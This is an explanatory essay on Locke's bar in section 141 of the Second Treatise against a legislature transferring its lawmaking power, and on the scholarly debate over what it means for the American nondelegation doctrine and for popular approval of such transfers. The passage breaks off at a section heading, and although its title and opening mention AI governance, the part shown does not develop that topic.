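# Locke's bar on transferring lawmaking power, the nondelegation doctrine, and handing government to AI

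## What does Locke argue in section 141 of the Second Treatise?

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, the English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) argues that governments get their authority from the consent of the people they govern and lose it when they abuse it. In section 141, a single paragraph, he argues that a legislature cannot transfer its power to make laws to anyone else, because it holds that power only by delegation from the people. American lawyers later used the paragraph to argue that Congress may not hand its lawmaking to other bodies, and they still disagree about what Locke meant. His argument also bears on proposals to let AI systems make rules that people must obey.

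The *Second Treatise* is the second half of *Two Treatises of Government*, which Locke published anonymously in 1689. He probably drafted the work in 1680 and 1681, according to Wikipedia's *Two Treatises of Government*. This was during the Exclusion Crisis, when the Whigs tried to stop Charles II's Catholic brother James from inheriting the English throne. Locke had returned from France in 1679 to help the Earl of Shaftesbury, who was part of that effort, and he fled to Holland in 1683 under growing suspicion, according to The Great Thinkers, a website on political philosophers. James became king, but the Glorious Revolution deposed him in 1688. Locke then wrote a preface presenting the whole work as a justification of that revolution, according to Britannica's *Two Treatises of Government*.

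Locke's named opponent was Sir Robert Filmer, who defended hereditary absolute monarchy as ordained by God. Filmer was long dead, but his essays came back into print in 1679 and his main work, *Patriarcha*, first appeared in 1680, according to Mack's *An Introduction to the Political Thought of John Locke*. If Filmer was right, subjects have no say in who makes their laws. Locke attacks Filmer sentence by sentence in the *First Treatise*, and in the *Second* he builds an alternative in which only the subjects can decide who makes their laws.

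### How a people gets a legislature

Locke starts from the state of nature, in which people have no common authority to settle their disputes. He holds that reason still teaches everyone a law, that no one ought to harm another in life, health, liberty or possessions, and that anybody may punish a person who breaks it. But everyone then judges his own case. Self-love makes people lenient with themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others too harshly. Locke sees government as the remedy for this partiality.

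Getting from there to a government takes two acts of consent, and section 141 depends on the distinction between them. First, individuals agree with one another to give up their private power of enforcing the law of nature and to form one community, which Locke calls "the people". The people then decide by majority who will make their laws. They may keep the power themselves or give it to a few men or to one. Locke calls whoever holds it "the legislative", so the term covers a king with lawmaking power as well as a parliament. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke’s Political Philosophy* points out that the Commons, the Lords and the King shared this power in the England of his day, because a law needed the agreement of all three. Later theorists call the people's power to choose a legislative "constituent power", meaning the power to set up or change a form of government, as opposed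 to the power to make ordinary laws under it.

Among forms of government, Locke preferred those in which an assembly makes the laws. He writes in section 94 that people could never feel safe until lawmaking power was held by "collective Bodies of Men", whose members must obey the laws they make. He also argues that an absolute monarch remains in the state of nature with his subjects, because no judge has authority over both.

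Because forming a people and choosing a legislative are separate acts, Locke distinguishes the dissolution of a society from the dissolution of its government. Foreign conquest usually destroys both. But a government can also collapse from within while the people remain one body, free to set up another legislative.

Locke holds that the legislative has its power as a trust. He writes in section 149 that it has "only a Fiduciary Power to act for certain ends", meaning that it holds the power for somebody else's benefit, here the people's. If it plainly neglects or works against those ends, it forfeits the power, which goes back to the people who gave it. In section 240 he argues that the people may judge whether it has done so, for the same reason that any man who appoints a trustee or deputy may judge how he performs and discard him.

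In section 134, which opens the chapter containing section 141, Locke says that the first positive law of every commonwealth (a law made by people, as opposed to the law of nature) is the one that establishes the legislative. He calls the legislative the supreme power, "sacred and unalterable in the hands where the Community have once placed it". No one else's edict has the force of law unless the legislative sanctions it, because without that sanction it would lack the society's consent. But the legislative is sacred because the community placed the power there. By that reasoning, the legislative has no more right than a king or a foreign prince to transfer the power to anyone else, which is what Locke argues in section 141.

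### The four limits on the legislative

In the rest of the chapter Locke lists four things that even a supreme legislative may not do.

1. It may not wield absolute, arbitrary power over people's lives and fortunes (section 135). It holds only what the members of the society pooled, and nobody can transfer more power than he has. No one has arbitrary power over his own life or anyone else's, so no one could have put such a power into the pool.
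2. It must govern by standing laws that it has made public, and through known judges, instead of by improvised decrees (sections 136 and 137). Otherwise people would be as unsure of their rights as in the state of nature, and they would now face a ruler with everybody's combined force at his command.
3. It may not take anyone's property without consent, which for taxes means the consent of the majority or of their chosen representatives (sections 138 to 140). Locke's illustration is an army. A general may order a soldier to almost certain death and hang him for refusing, yet he cannot take a farthing of the soldier's money. Obedience in battle serves the purpose for which the general has his power, and the soldier's money has nothing to do with it.
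4. It may not transfer the power of making laws to anyone else (section 141).

In section 142, Locke restates these limits and says they apply to every commonwealth, whatever its form. He also changes the wording of the last one. In section 141 he writes that the legislative "cannot" transfer its power, but in section 142 he writes that it "neither must nor can". The later wording makes a transfer wrong as well as ineffective, since a statute that names a new lawmaker would not give that lawmaker any authority.

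Unlike Locke's limits on arbitrary power, improvised decrees and the taking of property, which concern how a lawmaker rules, the bar on transfer concerns who the lawmaker is. So a substitute could publish clear and general laws, respect everyone's property, serve the public good better than the old parliament ever did, and still fail Locke's test. He objects in section 141 that substitutes have no right to govern, and nowhere claims there that they will govern badly.

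### The argument step by step

Section 141 is five sentences long, and Locke puts the conclusion first: "The Legislative cannot transfer the Power of Making Laws to any other hands." Rearranged so that the reasons come before the conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. The legislative's power is a delegated power. It came from the people, and the legislative has none of its own.
2. The people alone choose who makes laws, and in what form. Once they have agreed to obey laws that certain men make in certain forms, nobody else can name different men for them, and they owe no obedience to the laws of anyone they have not chosen.
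3. A grant of power conveys only the powers that the grantor put into it.
4. The people's grant was "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators".
5. Therefore the legislative has no power to appoint another lawmaker in its place.

Part of Locke's argument is about agency, the relation between a person (the principal) and someone who acts on his behalf (the agent). An agent's power comes from his principal and extends only as far as the principal grants, whether the agent is a parliament, a steward or a ship's captain. English lawyers already had a Latin maxim for the result, *delegata potestas non potest delegari*, "a delegated power cannot be delegated." For stewards and captains, though, the maxim is only a default, because an employer can give his steward permission in advance to name a deputy.

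The claim that only the people can choose their lawmakers (step 2) rests on consent and has no real counterpart in the law of stewards. It comes from Locke's premise that naturally free people come under a government only by agreeing to it. An ordinary agent who oversteps his authority wrongs his principal, and the two can often settle the matter between themselves, but a legislature that appoints a substitute subjects a whole population to commands from someone it never agreed to obey.

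The argument from consent is weaker if the consent isn't real, and readers of Locke have long doubted that it is. Hardly anyone has ever expressly agreed to be governed. Locke answered that consent can be tacit, so that merely travelling on a country's highway counts as agreeing to obey its laws while you are there. In the dispute that followed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the philosopher John Simmons agrees with Locke that only real consent creates a duty to obey, but thinks that most people have never given it. That would weaken the original lawmaker's claim to authority as well as the substitute's. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argues instead that past acts of consent matter much less in Locke than they seem to, and that a government's legitimacy depends on whether it now rules as natural law requires.

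Section 141 is hard to reconcile with Pitkin's reading, because Locke there rejects a lawmaker the people did not appoint without considering how well it governs. Still, her view helps show that anyone who wanted to get around the section would have to defend the claim that good rule can make up for a missing appointment.

The most vulnerable step in the argument is probably Locke's claim about what the people granted. He asserts, without giving evidence, that every people held back the power to name other lawmakers when it set up its legislative. But in section 243, at the very end of the book, the people place the legislative in an assembly and its successors, "with Direction and Authority for providing such Successors". That assembly can make legislators, within limits, because the people authorized it to. The easiest way to reconcile the two passages is to read section 141 as a presumption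 that a power to make laws does not include a power to make lawmakers unless the people grant it. It is harder to say how much of that power they could grant, or whether "transfer" covers every kind of delegation or only giving the power away for good.

### The guardian who names a replacement

A guardianship case illustrates the structure of Locke's argument. Suppose two parents write a will that makes their friend Ruth their son's guardian and gives her no other power. Some years later, Ruth gets tired of the role and signs a paper making her cousin Daniel the guardian. Her authority came from the parents, who presumably chose her because they knew her. They gave her the power to raise the boy, which does not include the power to choose who raises him. Daniel may be a better guardian than Ruth, but the paper gives him no authority, so the boy's school can ignore his signature.

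The example works only if neither the will nor the law lets Ruth name a successor. English law now lets a guardian appoint someone to take over after her death, as Child Law Advice explains. That fits the idea of a presumption rather well, because Ruth could not have given herself the power that Parliament could give guardians.

The example illustrates the agency half of Locke's argument better than the consent half, because the boy's parents chose Ruth but he is the one who has to obey her. In Locke's theory, the people both grant the power and live under it. A closer match would be an adult who signs a document naming a friend to make medical decisions for her if she becomes too ill to make them. If the friend passes the job to a stranger, the patient loses the agent she picked, and a person she never accepted decides what happens to her body.

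### What happens if the legislative does it anyway

Locke concludes that nobody has a duty to obey laws made by those whom the people have not appointed to make them. Such laws are made "without Authority", he writes in section 212. He also argues that altering the legislative dissolves the government, because the legislative unites the members of a commonwealth into one body with one will. The people may then set up a new legislative, and may resist anyone who tries to rule them without authority in the meantime.

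In most of his examples, a king puts his own will in place of the laws, stops the assembly from meeting, or changes how it is elected without the people's consent. The example closest to section 141 is in section 217, where Locke writes that the prince or the legislative also changes the legislative, and dissolves the government, by delivering the people into subjection to a foreign power, since people entered society to live under its own laws. Here the lawmakers themselves may give the power away, and nothing in the passage suggests that a properly conducted vote would make the transfer legitimate.

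A transfer can also break the trust. In section 222 Locke argues that a legislature that tries to "put into the hands of any other an Absolute Power" over people's lives, liberties and estates forfeits its own power, which returns to the people. A legislature that hands over unlimited power therefore both replaces the lawmaker the people chose and uses its power against the purpose for which it was given. If it instead handed limited power to a careful and public-spirited body, it would not create an absolute ruler, but it would still replace the people's chosen lawmaker.

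The new lawmaker could still gain a right to obedience later. In section 198, Locke writes that anyone who comes to power by a route the community's laws have not laid down has no such right until the people are free to consent and have actually consented.

Locke did not think this made government fragile. He replies that people are slow to give up their old forms of government and will put up with "many wrong and inconvenient Laws" before they act. It takes a long train of abuses, all tending the same way, to move them. He also turns the charge of encouraging rebellion against those who forcibly remove the legislative that the people set up. They are the rebels, he argues, because they bring back the rule of force that government was there to end. This is a decent answer about how often revolutions will happen but a weaker one about principle, since he never says how small a transfer would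 have to be to leave the government intact.

Locke also provides no ordinary way to stop such a transfer. No court in his theory can strike down a statute for moving lawmaking power elsewhere. The people hold supreme power but cannot use it until the government has dissolved, and no judge on earth can decide between them and a legislature that sets out to enslave or destroy them. They are left with what Locke calls an appeal to heaven, which in practice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, means taking up arms and letting God decide who is in the right.

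In the United States, judges came to decide the question under the nondelegation doctrine, the rule of constitutional law that a legislature may not delegate its legislative power. The legal scholar Wurman (2021), in *Nondelegation at the Founding*, traces this principle to section 141. *The Founders' Constitution*, a University of Chicago Press collection of documents behind the American Constitution, lists Locke's sections 134 to 142 first under Article I, Section 1, the clause that gives the federal legislative power to Congress.

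## Did Locke forbid all delegation, or only giving lawmaking power away for good?

Much of the dispute over section 141 is about what "transfer" means. A legislature can let somebody else use its power while keeping the right to supervise them and take the power back, which lawyers call delegation. Or it can give the power up for good, which they call alienation. Modern governments depend heavily on delegation. Legislatures let agencies write binding rules on things like food and air traffic, and can later cancel the rules or abolish the agency. If Locke's "transfer" includes delegation, much of this rulemaking looks illegitimate on his principles, but if it means only alienation, he forbade something that legislatures very rarely try to do.

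### The case for alienation

Mortenson and Bagley, two law professors at the University of Michigan, defend the narrower reading in *Delegation at the Founding* (2021). They mainly aim to show that the American Constitution did not originally contain a nondelegation doctrine, so they have to explain section 141, which the doctrine's defenders keep quoting.

They start from its opening lines, where Locke writes that the legislative cannot "transfer" its power because that power is only "delegated". They take the two words to mean different things. On their account, the people delegated lawmaking power and can therefore supervise the legislative and eventually take the power back. They read Locke as barring the legislative only from alienating that power, as a man who sells a field gives up any say over it.

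They cite two passages of the *First Treatise* to show that Locke generally used "transfer" this way. In section 88, Locke asks why children inherit from parents who died "without actually transferring their right to another". In section 100, he writes that a father cannot "alien" (an old form of "alienate") his power over his child, though he may perhaps forfeit it. Locke imagines a father who sells or gives his child to a man who then abandons it. That man gets no claim to the child's obedience. A stranger who finds the child and raises it does get a claim, but through his own care rather than the father's grant.

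Section 100 is the better evidence, because "alien" and "transfer" are nearly synonymous there and because fathers routinely lent out their authority. Mortenson and Bagley quote the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that a father may delegate part of his parental power to a tutor or schoolmaster. So, at least for parents, a ban on transferring power can coexist with freedom to delegate it.

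They also cite section 238 of the *Second Treatise*, in which a king makes himself dependent on a foreign ruler and subjects his kingdom to that ruler. The king loses his own power by this "as it were, alienation of his kingdom", but he transfers no right to the foreigner. The passage is weaker evidence of Locke's own usage than it looks, because he is translating William Barclay, a defender of absolute monarchy, to show that even Barclay thought a king could forfeit his crown. Still, the English words are Locke's, and he clearly agreed with the conclusion.

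Other writers of the period drew the distinction more openly. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes treats transferring a right as one way of laying it down, after which the giver can no longer stand in the recipient's way. The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf wrote in 1672 that some kinds of authority "cannot be transferred from us to another" but that other people may exercise them by delegation, provided they hold all their authority from the original owner. Mortenson and Bagley find this same rule in section 141. Pufendorf's statement shows that the idea was available to Locke when he wrote, though Locke never states it.

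Mortenson and Bagley's best argument is probably that Locke wrote section 141 to rebut defenders of absolute monarchy, not because he was worried about bureaucrats. Those defenders claimed that the people had alienated their power to the king and so had nothing left to take back. The French jurist Jean Bodin argued in 1576 that a people who give a ruler absolute power without conditions have renounced it, just as an owner might hand over full title to his property. Francis Bacon, the English lawyer and philosopher, made a similar claim about Parliament, holding that it could "extinguish or transfer" its own authority and that an act abolishing all future parliaments and giving their authority to the king would be valid. Thomas Rutherforth, an English jurist who discussed section 141 in the 1750s, also took it to be about alienation.

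They are probably right about what worried Locke most. But a writer can answer a particular threat with a general principle, and Locke mentions neither kings nor absolute power in section 141. In section 222, he explicitly condemns a legislature that gives someone absolute power. If section 141 were only about voting a country into absolute monarchy, it would be a little strange for him not to mention monarchy there.

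English practice also suggests that Locke did not forbid all delegation. In 1539 Parliament let Henry VIII issue proclamations that his subjects had to obey as though Parliament had enacted them. It later repealed that statute but kept giving officials narrower powers to make rules. Mortenson and Bagley cite historians who found many examples from the sixteenth century onwards, including during wars and outbreaks of disease. If Locke thought all such delegation illegitimate, one might expect him to have said so somewhere.

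### Did Locke use the word so strictly?

Wurman, who defends the nondelegation doctrine, replies that Locke did not use "transfer" consistently. In section 135, Locke argues that the legislature cannot have arbitrary power because "no Body can transfer to another more power than he has in himself". The transfer he describes there is the people's grant of power to the legislature, which Mortenson and Bagley themselves say was only a delegation. Wurman concludes that "transfer" in section 135 has to mean "delegate".

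This is a good example but not a decisive one, because Locke treats the individuals' grant to the community and the community's grant to the legislative as one. The community can take its grant back, but Locke writes in section 243 that the power individuals gave up never returns to them as long as the society lasts. So Mortenson and Bagley could answer that "transfer" refers to the permanent grant. The maxim is also true of both loans and gifts, since nobody can lend or give away a car he doesn't own.

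Section 141 itself contains a better counterexample. Locke writes that a "positive voluntary Grant" from the people "conveyed" power to the legislative, and both terms are used for passing property from one owner to another. But he has just called this same power delegated, and the people can take it back. He does not seem to have used separate words for lending power and giving it away, so it is risky to rest much on a single verb.

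Wurman adds that a ban on alienation alone would forbid nothing. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress can take back any power by repealing the statute that granted it, and no statute could count as alienation. Mortenson and Bagley more or less concede this. They say that to alienate its power, Congress would have to pass something like a law transferring all its authority to the President forever, and that even this would fail, because Congress cannot stop its successors from legislating.

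This is a strong point about American law, since on the narrower reading Locke's rule is true but almost useless to anyone who wants to challenge a statute. It is a good deal weaker as a point about Locke, because Bacon thought that an English parliament could end itself. He compared it to a man who can kill another man but cannot keep him alive and stop him breathing. In the same way, a parliament could destroy its authority but could not limit that authority while it lasted. The rule against binding successors would not stop a parliament from abolishing parliaments, since no successor would be left to repeal anything. In the 1680s, then, a ban only on giving lawmaking power away for good would have contradicted a claim that a famous lawyer had made in print.

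### When the recipient has a veto

Wurman also argues that delegating power to the President amounts to alienation in practice, because the power is so hard to get back. If Congress lets the President make rules on some subject, it must pass another statute to take that power back, and the President can veto the statute. Wurman writes that getting the power back is possible but "exceedingly difficult".

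Congressman John Randolph made the same point in 1803, when the House was debating a bill to let President Thomas Jefferson govern Louisiana, which the United States had just bought from France. Randolph warned that the power "may be irrevocable until Congress shall have made legislative provision", because the President and a small minority of either house could prevent Congress from taking it back.

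The voting rules support his point, because Congress can give the President a power by simple majorities but needs two-thirds of the votes in each house to take it back over a veto. If every member votes, a President who wants to keep the power needs the support of only 146 of the 435 representatives or 34 of the 100 senators. So a large majority of Congress could want to take the power back and be unable to do so.

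Philip Hamburger, a law professor at Columbia, distinguishes delegating a power from divesting oneself of it. In *Delegating or Divesting?* (2020), he defines a delegated power as one that the giver can take back at will. A Secretary of the Interior delegates when she lets a subordinate make certain decisions, because she can take that authority back whenever she likes. Congress also delegates when it gives work to the Congressional Budget Office. But when Congress gives legislative power to the President, it can't count on recovering it, so Hamburger thinks "delegation" is the wrong word. In his view, Congress has divested itself of a power that the Constitution placed in it.

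He draws the term from the Constitution, which says that the legislative powers it grants "shall be vested" in Congress and uses similar language for the President and the courts. He infers from this that Congress may neither vest those powers in anyone else nor divest itself of them. He would replace the nondelegation doctrine with this rule, which he considers stricter and better grounded in the text.

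Hamburger agrees with Mortenson and Bagley that delegation means a grant the giver can take back, but they disagree about whether a grant to the President qualifies. Mortenson and Bagley say it does, because Congress remains free to legislate on the same subject, just as it could override the governments it set up in federal territories. Wurman answers that a territorial government was subordinate to Congress, and the President isn't.

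Wurman's answer is right about rank but less convincing about the veto. Congress also needed a statute to override a territorial law, and the President could have vetoed it. But a President usually has little reason to protect a territory's power and an obvious reason to protect his own. So the veto argument is strong when whoever receives a power can also block its return. It is much weaker when the recipient is an agency that the President would be happy to see abolished, and it fails in a country where the executive has no veto.

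Congress can also write an end date into the grant, so that the power expires without a bill the President could veto. The Louisiana act did this by giving Jefferson his powers only until that session of Congress ended or Congress provided for the territory's government, whichever came first.

In section 152, Locke writes that the legislature can replace an executive "at pleasure", unless he also has a share in making laws. Such an executive is subordinate only as far as he chooses to be, "which one may certainly conclude will be but very little". Locke had the English king in mind. The American President's veto puts him partly in the same position, though it is weaker than the king's because Congress can override it.

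Locke does not say that giving such an executive more power amounts to alienation. He describes the arrangement as one that some commonwealths have, and he seems to accept it. But he warns that the legislative may be unable to take power back from an executive of this kind. Anyone who defends a grant on Lockean grounds by saying that the legislative can revoke it has to address that warning.

### What Locke lets the legislative hand out

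Both sides' readings must be consistent with the powers that Locke plainly allows other people to have, including the power to carry out the laws. In section 153, he writes that when the legislative has put this power "into other hands", it can take it back when it finds cause and punish the people who misused it. In section 152, he writes that lesser officials have only the authority "by positive grant and commission delegated to them", and that all of them answer to somebody.

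In section 153, Locke describes a legislative that grants officers the power to execute laws, watches how they use it, and takes it back. He uses "delegated" for powers held under supervision. This seems to support Mortenson and Bagley, who think Congress relates to an agency in the same way. But nowhere in these sections does Locke say that the legislative may let others make laws and later take back that power.

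In section 141, Locke denies that the legislative can take its authority to make laws and "place it in other hands". In section 153, he describes almost the same act, done with the execution of the laws, and says that the legislative keeps "a power still to resume it". If a right to take the power back were enough to make a grant of lawmaking legitimate, section 141 was the natural place to say so, but Locke doesn't mention such a right there. He also restates the rule in section 142 without relying on the word "transfer" alone. He adds that the legislative may not "place" the power anywhere except where the people have placed it, and a power can be placed somewhere temporarily.

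Locke also lets the executive do a great deal without instruction from the legislative. He calls this prerogative, and in section 160 he defines it as a power to use one's own judgment for the public good where the law gives no direction, and sometimes even to go against the law. He allows it because the legislative is not always sitting, it usually has too many members to act quickly, nobody can foresee every emergency, and some laws would do harm if officials applied them rigidly. In section 159 he gives the example of pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading.

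Prerogative is a wide power, but Locke says the people judge its use by whether it tends to their good. They may limit it by law when a ruler abuses it, and in section 163 Locke denies that this takes away anything that belonged to the ruler. In section 166 he warns that good princes are dangerous to liberty, because the people allow a wise ruler freedom that his successors then treat as a right of the office.

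The discretion Locke allows under prerogative doesn't show that he would have accepted an agency writing rules under a statute, because prerogative doesn't come from the legislature. In section 159 he derives it from the law of nature, and in section 164 he says that it is nothing but the people's permission to their rulers. So it is no precedent for a legislature that hands its own power to someone else. Prerogative is also mainly a power to act where the law gives no guidance, which Locke calls "the power of doing public good without a rule". Using it to knock down a house in a fire is different from making a standing rule about which houses people may build.

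Locke's idea of prerogative does count against some broad versions of the nondelegation doctrine. He thought much of government had to be left to the judgment of whoever was in charge at the time, and he did not think this discretion turned an executive into a lawmaker. American lawyers, by contrast, often argue that a statute gives officials so much discretion that they have in effect become lawmakers.

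Locke's remarks on elections are harder to fit with a strict reading. By the 1680s some English towns had almost vanished but still sent members to Parliament. Locke says in section 157 that no inferior power can alter the legislative the people set up. Yet in section 158 he allows the king to correct the distribution of seats, and he mentions the king's power to create new corporations (chartered towns) with their own representatives. This looks like a king making legislators, but Locke argues that a king who did it fairly would not have set up a new legislative but "restored the old and true one". He evidently cared whether a change carried out the people's original design or replaced it, and he was willing to let an official carry out part of that design.

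### Which reading fits the text better

Hamburger thinks Locke barred any transfer of legislative power, revocable or not. He relies partly on section 22, where Locke says that liberty in society means being under no legislative power except the one established by consent, and under no law except what that legislative enacts. He also cites an early reader, John Snell, who applied section 141 this way. In 1716 a Parliament elected for three years passed the Septennial Act, which extended its own term to seven. Snell, a Tory member from Gloucester, quoted Locke against it. Hamburger describes the act as a revocable delegation from a three-year parliament to a seven-year one, and infers that Snell thought Locke's rule covered revocable grants.

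The Septennial Act is an awkward example because the members kept their own power for four more years, without asking the voters, rather than lending it to someone they could supervise. Snell had a fair Lockean complaint, because a body appointed only to make laws had in effect appointed the lawmakers for the next four years. But a reader who thought section 141 covered only irrevocable grants could have made the same complaint, since the voters had no way to take the power back during those years.

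The reasoning in section 141 gives Hamburger and Wurman stronger support. It depends on who chose the lawmaker, and the legislative's power to dismiss a substitute next year doesn't change who chose him. For as long as he makes laws, the people live under a lawmaker they didn't appoint. And if the legislative was authorized "not to make Legislators", it may not make temporary ones either. Similarly, if Ruth, the guardian in the earlier example, signs the boy over to her cousin for a year and keeps the right to end the arrangement, she is still trying to appoint a guardian.

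Mortenson and Bagley could reply with Pufendorf's idea that delegated authority still belongs to the person who delegated it. On this view, people who obey an agency's rule made under a statute are obeying their chosen legislature, because it enacted the law telling them to follow the rule. This argument has some merit, and Locke leaves room for it in section 134, where he requires the legislative's "Sanction" for anyone else's edict. He doesn't say whether the legislative has to approve each edict or can approve a whole class of them in advance.

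Taken to its limit, though, the reply would let a parliament pass one sentence telling everyone to obey whatever a certain duke decrees, go home, and claim that people were still obeying Parliament, as long as it kept the right to come back and repeal the sentence. It is very hard to believe that Locke would have accepted this, since he thought the people had said "other Men" could not make laws for them without their choice.

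So section 141 is better read as barring the legislative from setting up another lawmaker at all, even one it could later remove. Mortenson and Bagley are right that Locke was thinking mostly of permanent surrender and that he did not object to officials exercising a lot of judgment. But they rely too heavily on one word, and their reading gives the argument from consent little role. The broader reading still gives the nondelegation doctrine's defenders less support than many of them want, because it covers only the making of laws, and Locke never says exactly where making a law stops and executing one begins.

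A statute might order ships from plague-infected ports to wait offshore, and leave the king's council to name the ports and set the number of days. The council's list would bind captains as a law does, but it would also carry out a decision Parliament had already made, using information Parliament could not have had when it voted. Locke's reasons for prerogative suggest that he would have let the council write the list. If the statute instead told the council to make whatever rules it thought best for shipping, his argument about legislators would count heavily against it. The *Second Treatise* offers no test for cases between these two. Mortenson and Bagley can therefore accept that the legislature may never delegate lawmaking, even temporarily, and still defend most agencies, since they also argue that making rules under a statute is a way of executing it.

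## Could the people themselves approve such a transfer?

In section 141 Locke says that only the people can decide who makes their laws, so the legislature cannot transfer that power itself. A parliament that wanted to hand its power to a duke could ask the people to approve the transfer first, but whether their approval would make it legitimate depends on what they approved.

In section 141 Locke objects only to a parliament giving the duke its power without asking the people, because its members claim a right of appointment that belongs to the people. His objection doesn't apply if the people themselves make the duke their lawmaker, whether for ten years or for life. It also doesn't apply if they give him absolute power over them and promise never to take it back. But Locke argues separately that nobody can grant absolute power, and that argument applies to the people as well as to parliaments.

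### Whom the people may appoint

In section 132, Locke says the majority can keep the power of making laws or give it to a few men or to one. It can make a monarchy hereditary, or give a king power for life and then choose his successor. It can also mix these forms. If it grants the power for "any limited time", the community may place it "anew into what hands they please" when that time ends.

Locke would therefore have had to accept a people's decision to make a duke its only lawmaker for ten years, though he would have thought it unwise. In section 138 he warns that sole rulers and assemblies that never dissolve are likely to develop separate interests and take what they like from everyone else. In section 107 he explains why early peoples chose single rulers. They had grown up obeying their fathers, had little property to quarrel over, needed a general more than laws, and had no experience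 of tyranny. Later generations had worse rulers and looked for ways to restrain them. Locke offers this history as a reason to choose better, and doesn't suggest the early rulers lacked authority.

Section 132 is harder to square with section 90, where Locke calls absolute monarchy "inconsistent with Civil Society" because no judge stands over the monarch. Such a monarchy sounds a lot like one of those he permits in section 132. He probably means that a lawful monarch governs by published laws, leaves disputes to known judges and obeys the laws himself, while an absolute one does as he pleases. If so, a people that appoints a single lawmaker also has to make sure that somebody can judge him, and Locke doesn't explain how.

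### What no people can give away

Locke argues in section 135 that no one can transfer more power than he has. This applies to the people too, so they cannot grant anyone absolute power over themselves. The argument rests on a religious premise. In section 6 Locke describes human beings as God's workmanship and property, so nobody may destroy himself, and nobody can license a ruler to destroy him. Even a unanimous vote could not grant this power, because people who each lack a power still lack it when they act together.

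Locke argues in section 137 that people form governments to be safer, so nobody would want to make such a grant. He thinks someone exposed to the arbitrary will of one man who commands 100,000 others is worse off than someone exposed to the arbitrary wills of 100,000 separate men, because the first has disarmed himself and armed his ruler. In section 131 he adds that we cannot suppose a rational creature would change his condition "with an intention to be worse".

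The argument from rationality needs no theology, but it is weaker. It tells us how to read a vague grant, since we shouldn't assume that people meant to give up everything. But if they voted for a measure that explicitly granted absolute power, we would have good evidence that they meant it. Locke seems to see the problem, because he writes that people would not intend such a grant "had they a power so to do", which refers back to his argument in section 135 that they have no such power. Anyone who rejects his theology needs another reason why consent cannot create absolute rule. John Stuart Mill gives one in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that a man who sells himself into slavery uses his freedom to end it, which defeats the purpose of respecting his choice.

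A grant of power can be permanent without being absolute, and Locke is more lenient about permanence. In section 243 he lets a society place lawmaking in an assembly and its successors for ever. The people have then given up their political power "and cannot resume it" while that government lasts. But in section 149 he writes that the community "perpetually retains" the power to save itself, even from its own legislators. In section 168 he adds that the people must judge for themselves whether their rulers' conduct justifies resistance, and that "this Judgment they cannot part with". So Locke would hold the people to a promise not to take power back on a whim, but in his view they cannot bind themselves to leave it with a ruler who sets out to enslave them.

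Locke widens this limit in section 149, where he writes that no society can deliver up its preservation, "or consequently the means of it", to another's absolute will. In section 220 he adds that telling people they may set up a new legislature once their chains are on is "rather Mockery than Relief", so they have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. A constitution might let the people dismiss their ruler but give him every weapon in the country and control of every newspaper. They would keep the right to save themselves but lose the means, and Locke's reasoning seems to rule that out too.

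### When the people may act

A popular vote may also come at the wrong time, because Locke lets the people use their supreme power only once the government has dissolved. In section 243 he says that lawmaking power returns to them when a term they have set runs out, or when those in authority forfeit it by misconduct. Neither has happened in an ordinary referendum, where Parliament is still sitting, those in authority have done nothing to forfeit their power, and the government asks voters whether the duke should make the laws from January.

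Section 242 comes closest. If a prince and some of the people disagree about an important matter on which the law is silent or doubtful, Locke thinks the proper umpire is "the Body of the People", since they granted the trust and can say how far they meant it to extend. But a people acting as umpire is interpreting a grant it has already made, not making a new one.

Later writers on constituent power have often been less strict. The French clergyman Emmanuel Sieyès, who made the term famous, argued in *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789) that a nation cannot bind itself to its own constitution and that its will is always law, subject only to natural law. If he was right, the people can replace their lawmaker at any time. Locke wanted them to be able to remove a tyrant, but he also wanted a legislative that could govern without constant fear of dismissal.

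Locke's theory could accommodate a referendum on such a transfer if the people reserved the power to approve it from the start. In section 132, Locke allows them to mix forms of government "as they think good", so they could leave ordinary lawmaking to a parliament and keep the power to approve any change in who makes the laws. Voters who used that power would be acting as part of the legislative, under a government that still existed. Ireland has something like this arrangement, since it can amend its constitution only by referendum.

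Without such a provision, a parliament might try to return its power to the people so that they could place it elsewhere. If the people have promised not to take the power back, that promise protects parliament, so parliament could perhaps release them from it, as a tenant can surrender a lease early. Locke doesn't discuss this, but he would have had good reason to be suspicious, because a parliament that returned power this way could also pick the date, write the question and count the votes. In section 222 he treats it as a grave breach of trust when a ruler secures electors in advance and tells them whom to choose.

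### Dissenters and children

Suppose the people may act, and 55 per cent of them vote for the duke. Locke holds in section 95 that nobody comes under political power without his own consent, yet he thinks the other 45 per cent must obey. He reconciles the two by distinguishing consent to join a community from consent to each of its decisions. Everyone who joined agreed to accept what the majority decided.

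He gives two arguments for this. In section 96 he says that a single body must move one way, "whither the greater force carries it". That may explain why crowds move, but it doesn't show that the smaller part has a duty to follow. His practical argument in section 98 is better. Illness and business keep people away from meetings, and their opinions and interests conflict, so a society that needed everybody's agreement would not last a day. This shows that some rule short of unanimity is necessary, but not that a bare majority should be enough to replace a country's lawmaker. In section 99, Locke allows founders to agree expressly on a number larger than a majority.

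The same section protects dissenters. Members give the majority only the power "necessary to the ends for which they unite into society". A majority can appoint a lawmaker whom the minority detests, because a society needs some lawmaker, but it can't put the minority under absolute power, because no member gave it that power. This is true whether the majority is 51 per cent or 99 per cent.

People born after the vote are a harder case for Locke's theory. In section 116 he writes that a man "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity". It seems to follow that no generation could set up a legislative to last for ever, which section 243 allows. Locke answers that each child, on coming of age, decides separately whether to join the society as it stands, so a permanent grant lasts only because each generation accepts it again. A father can attach conditions to his land,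 so a son who wants the estate has to accept the government that comes with it. Someone who merely lives in the country must obey its laws while he is there, though Locke denies in section 122 that this makes him a member.

That acceptance means less when refusing is nearly impossible. In section 121 Locke imagines that a man who has never expressly joined a commonwealth can sell his land and enter another, or help start a new one in an empty part of the world. Today nobody can start a commonwealth on empty land, and most people would find it very hard to move to another country. So the longer a grant of lawmaking power runs, the more it relies on the supposed consent of people nobody asked. Voters who took section 116 seriously would probably set an end date within their own lifetimes.

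### Rutherforth's question

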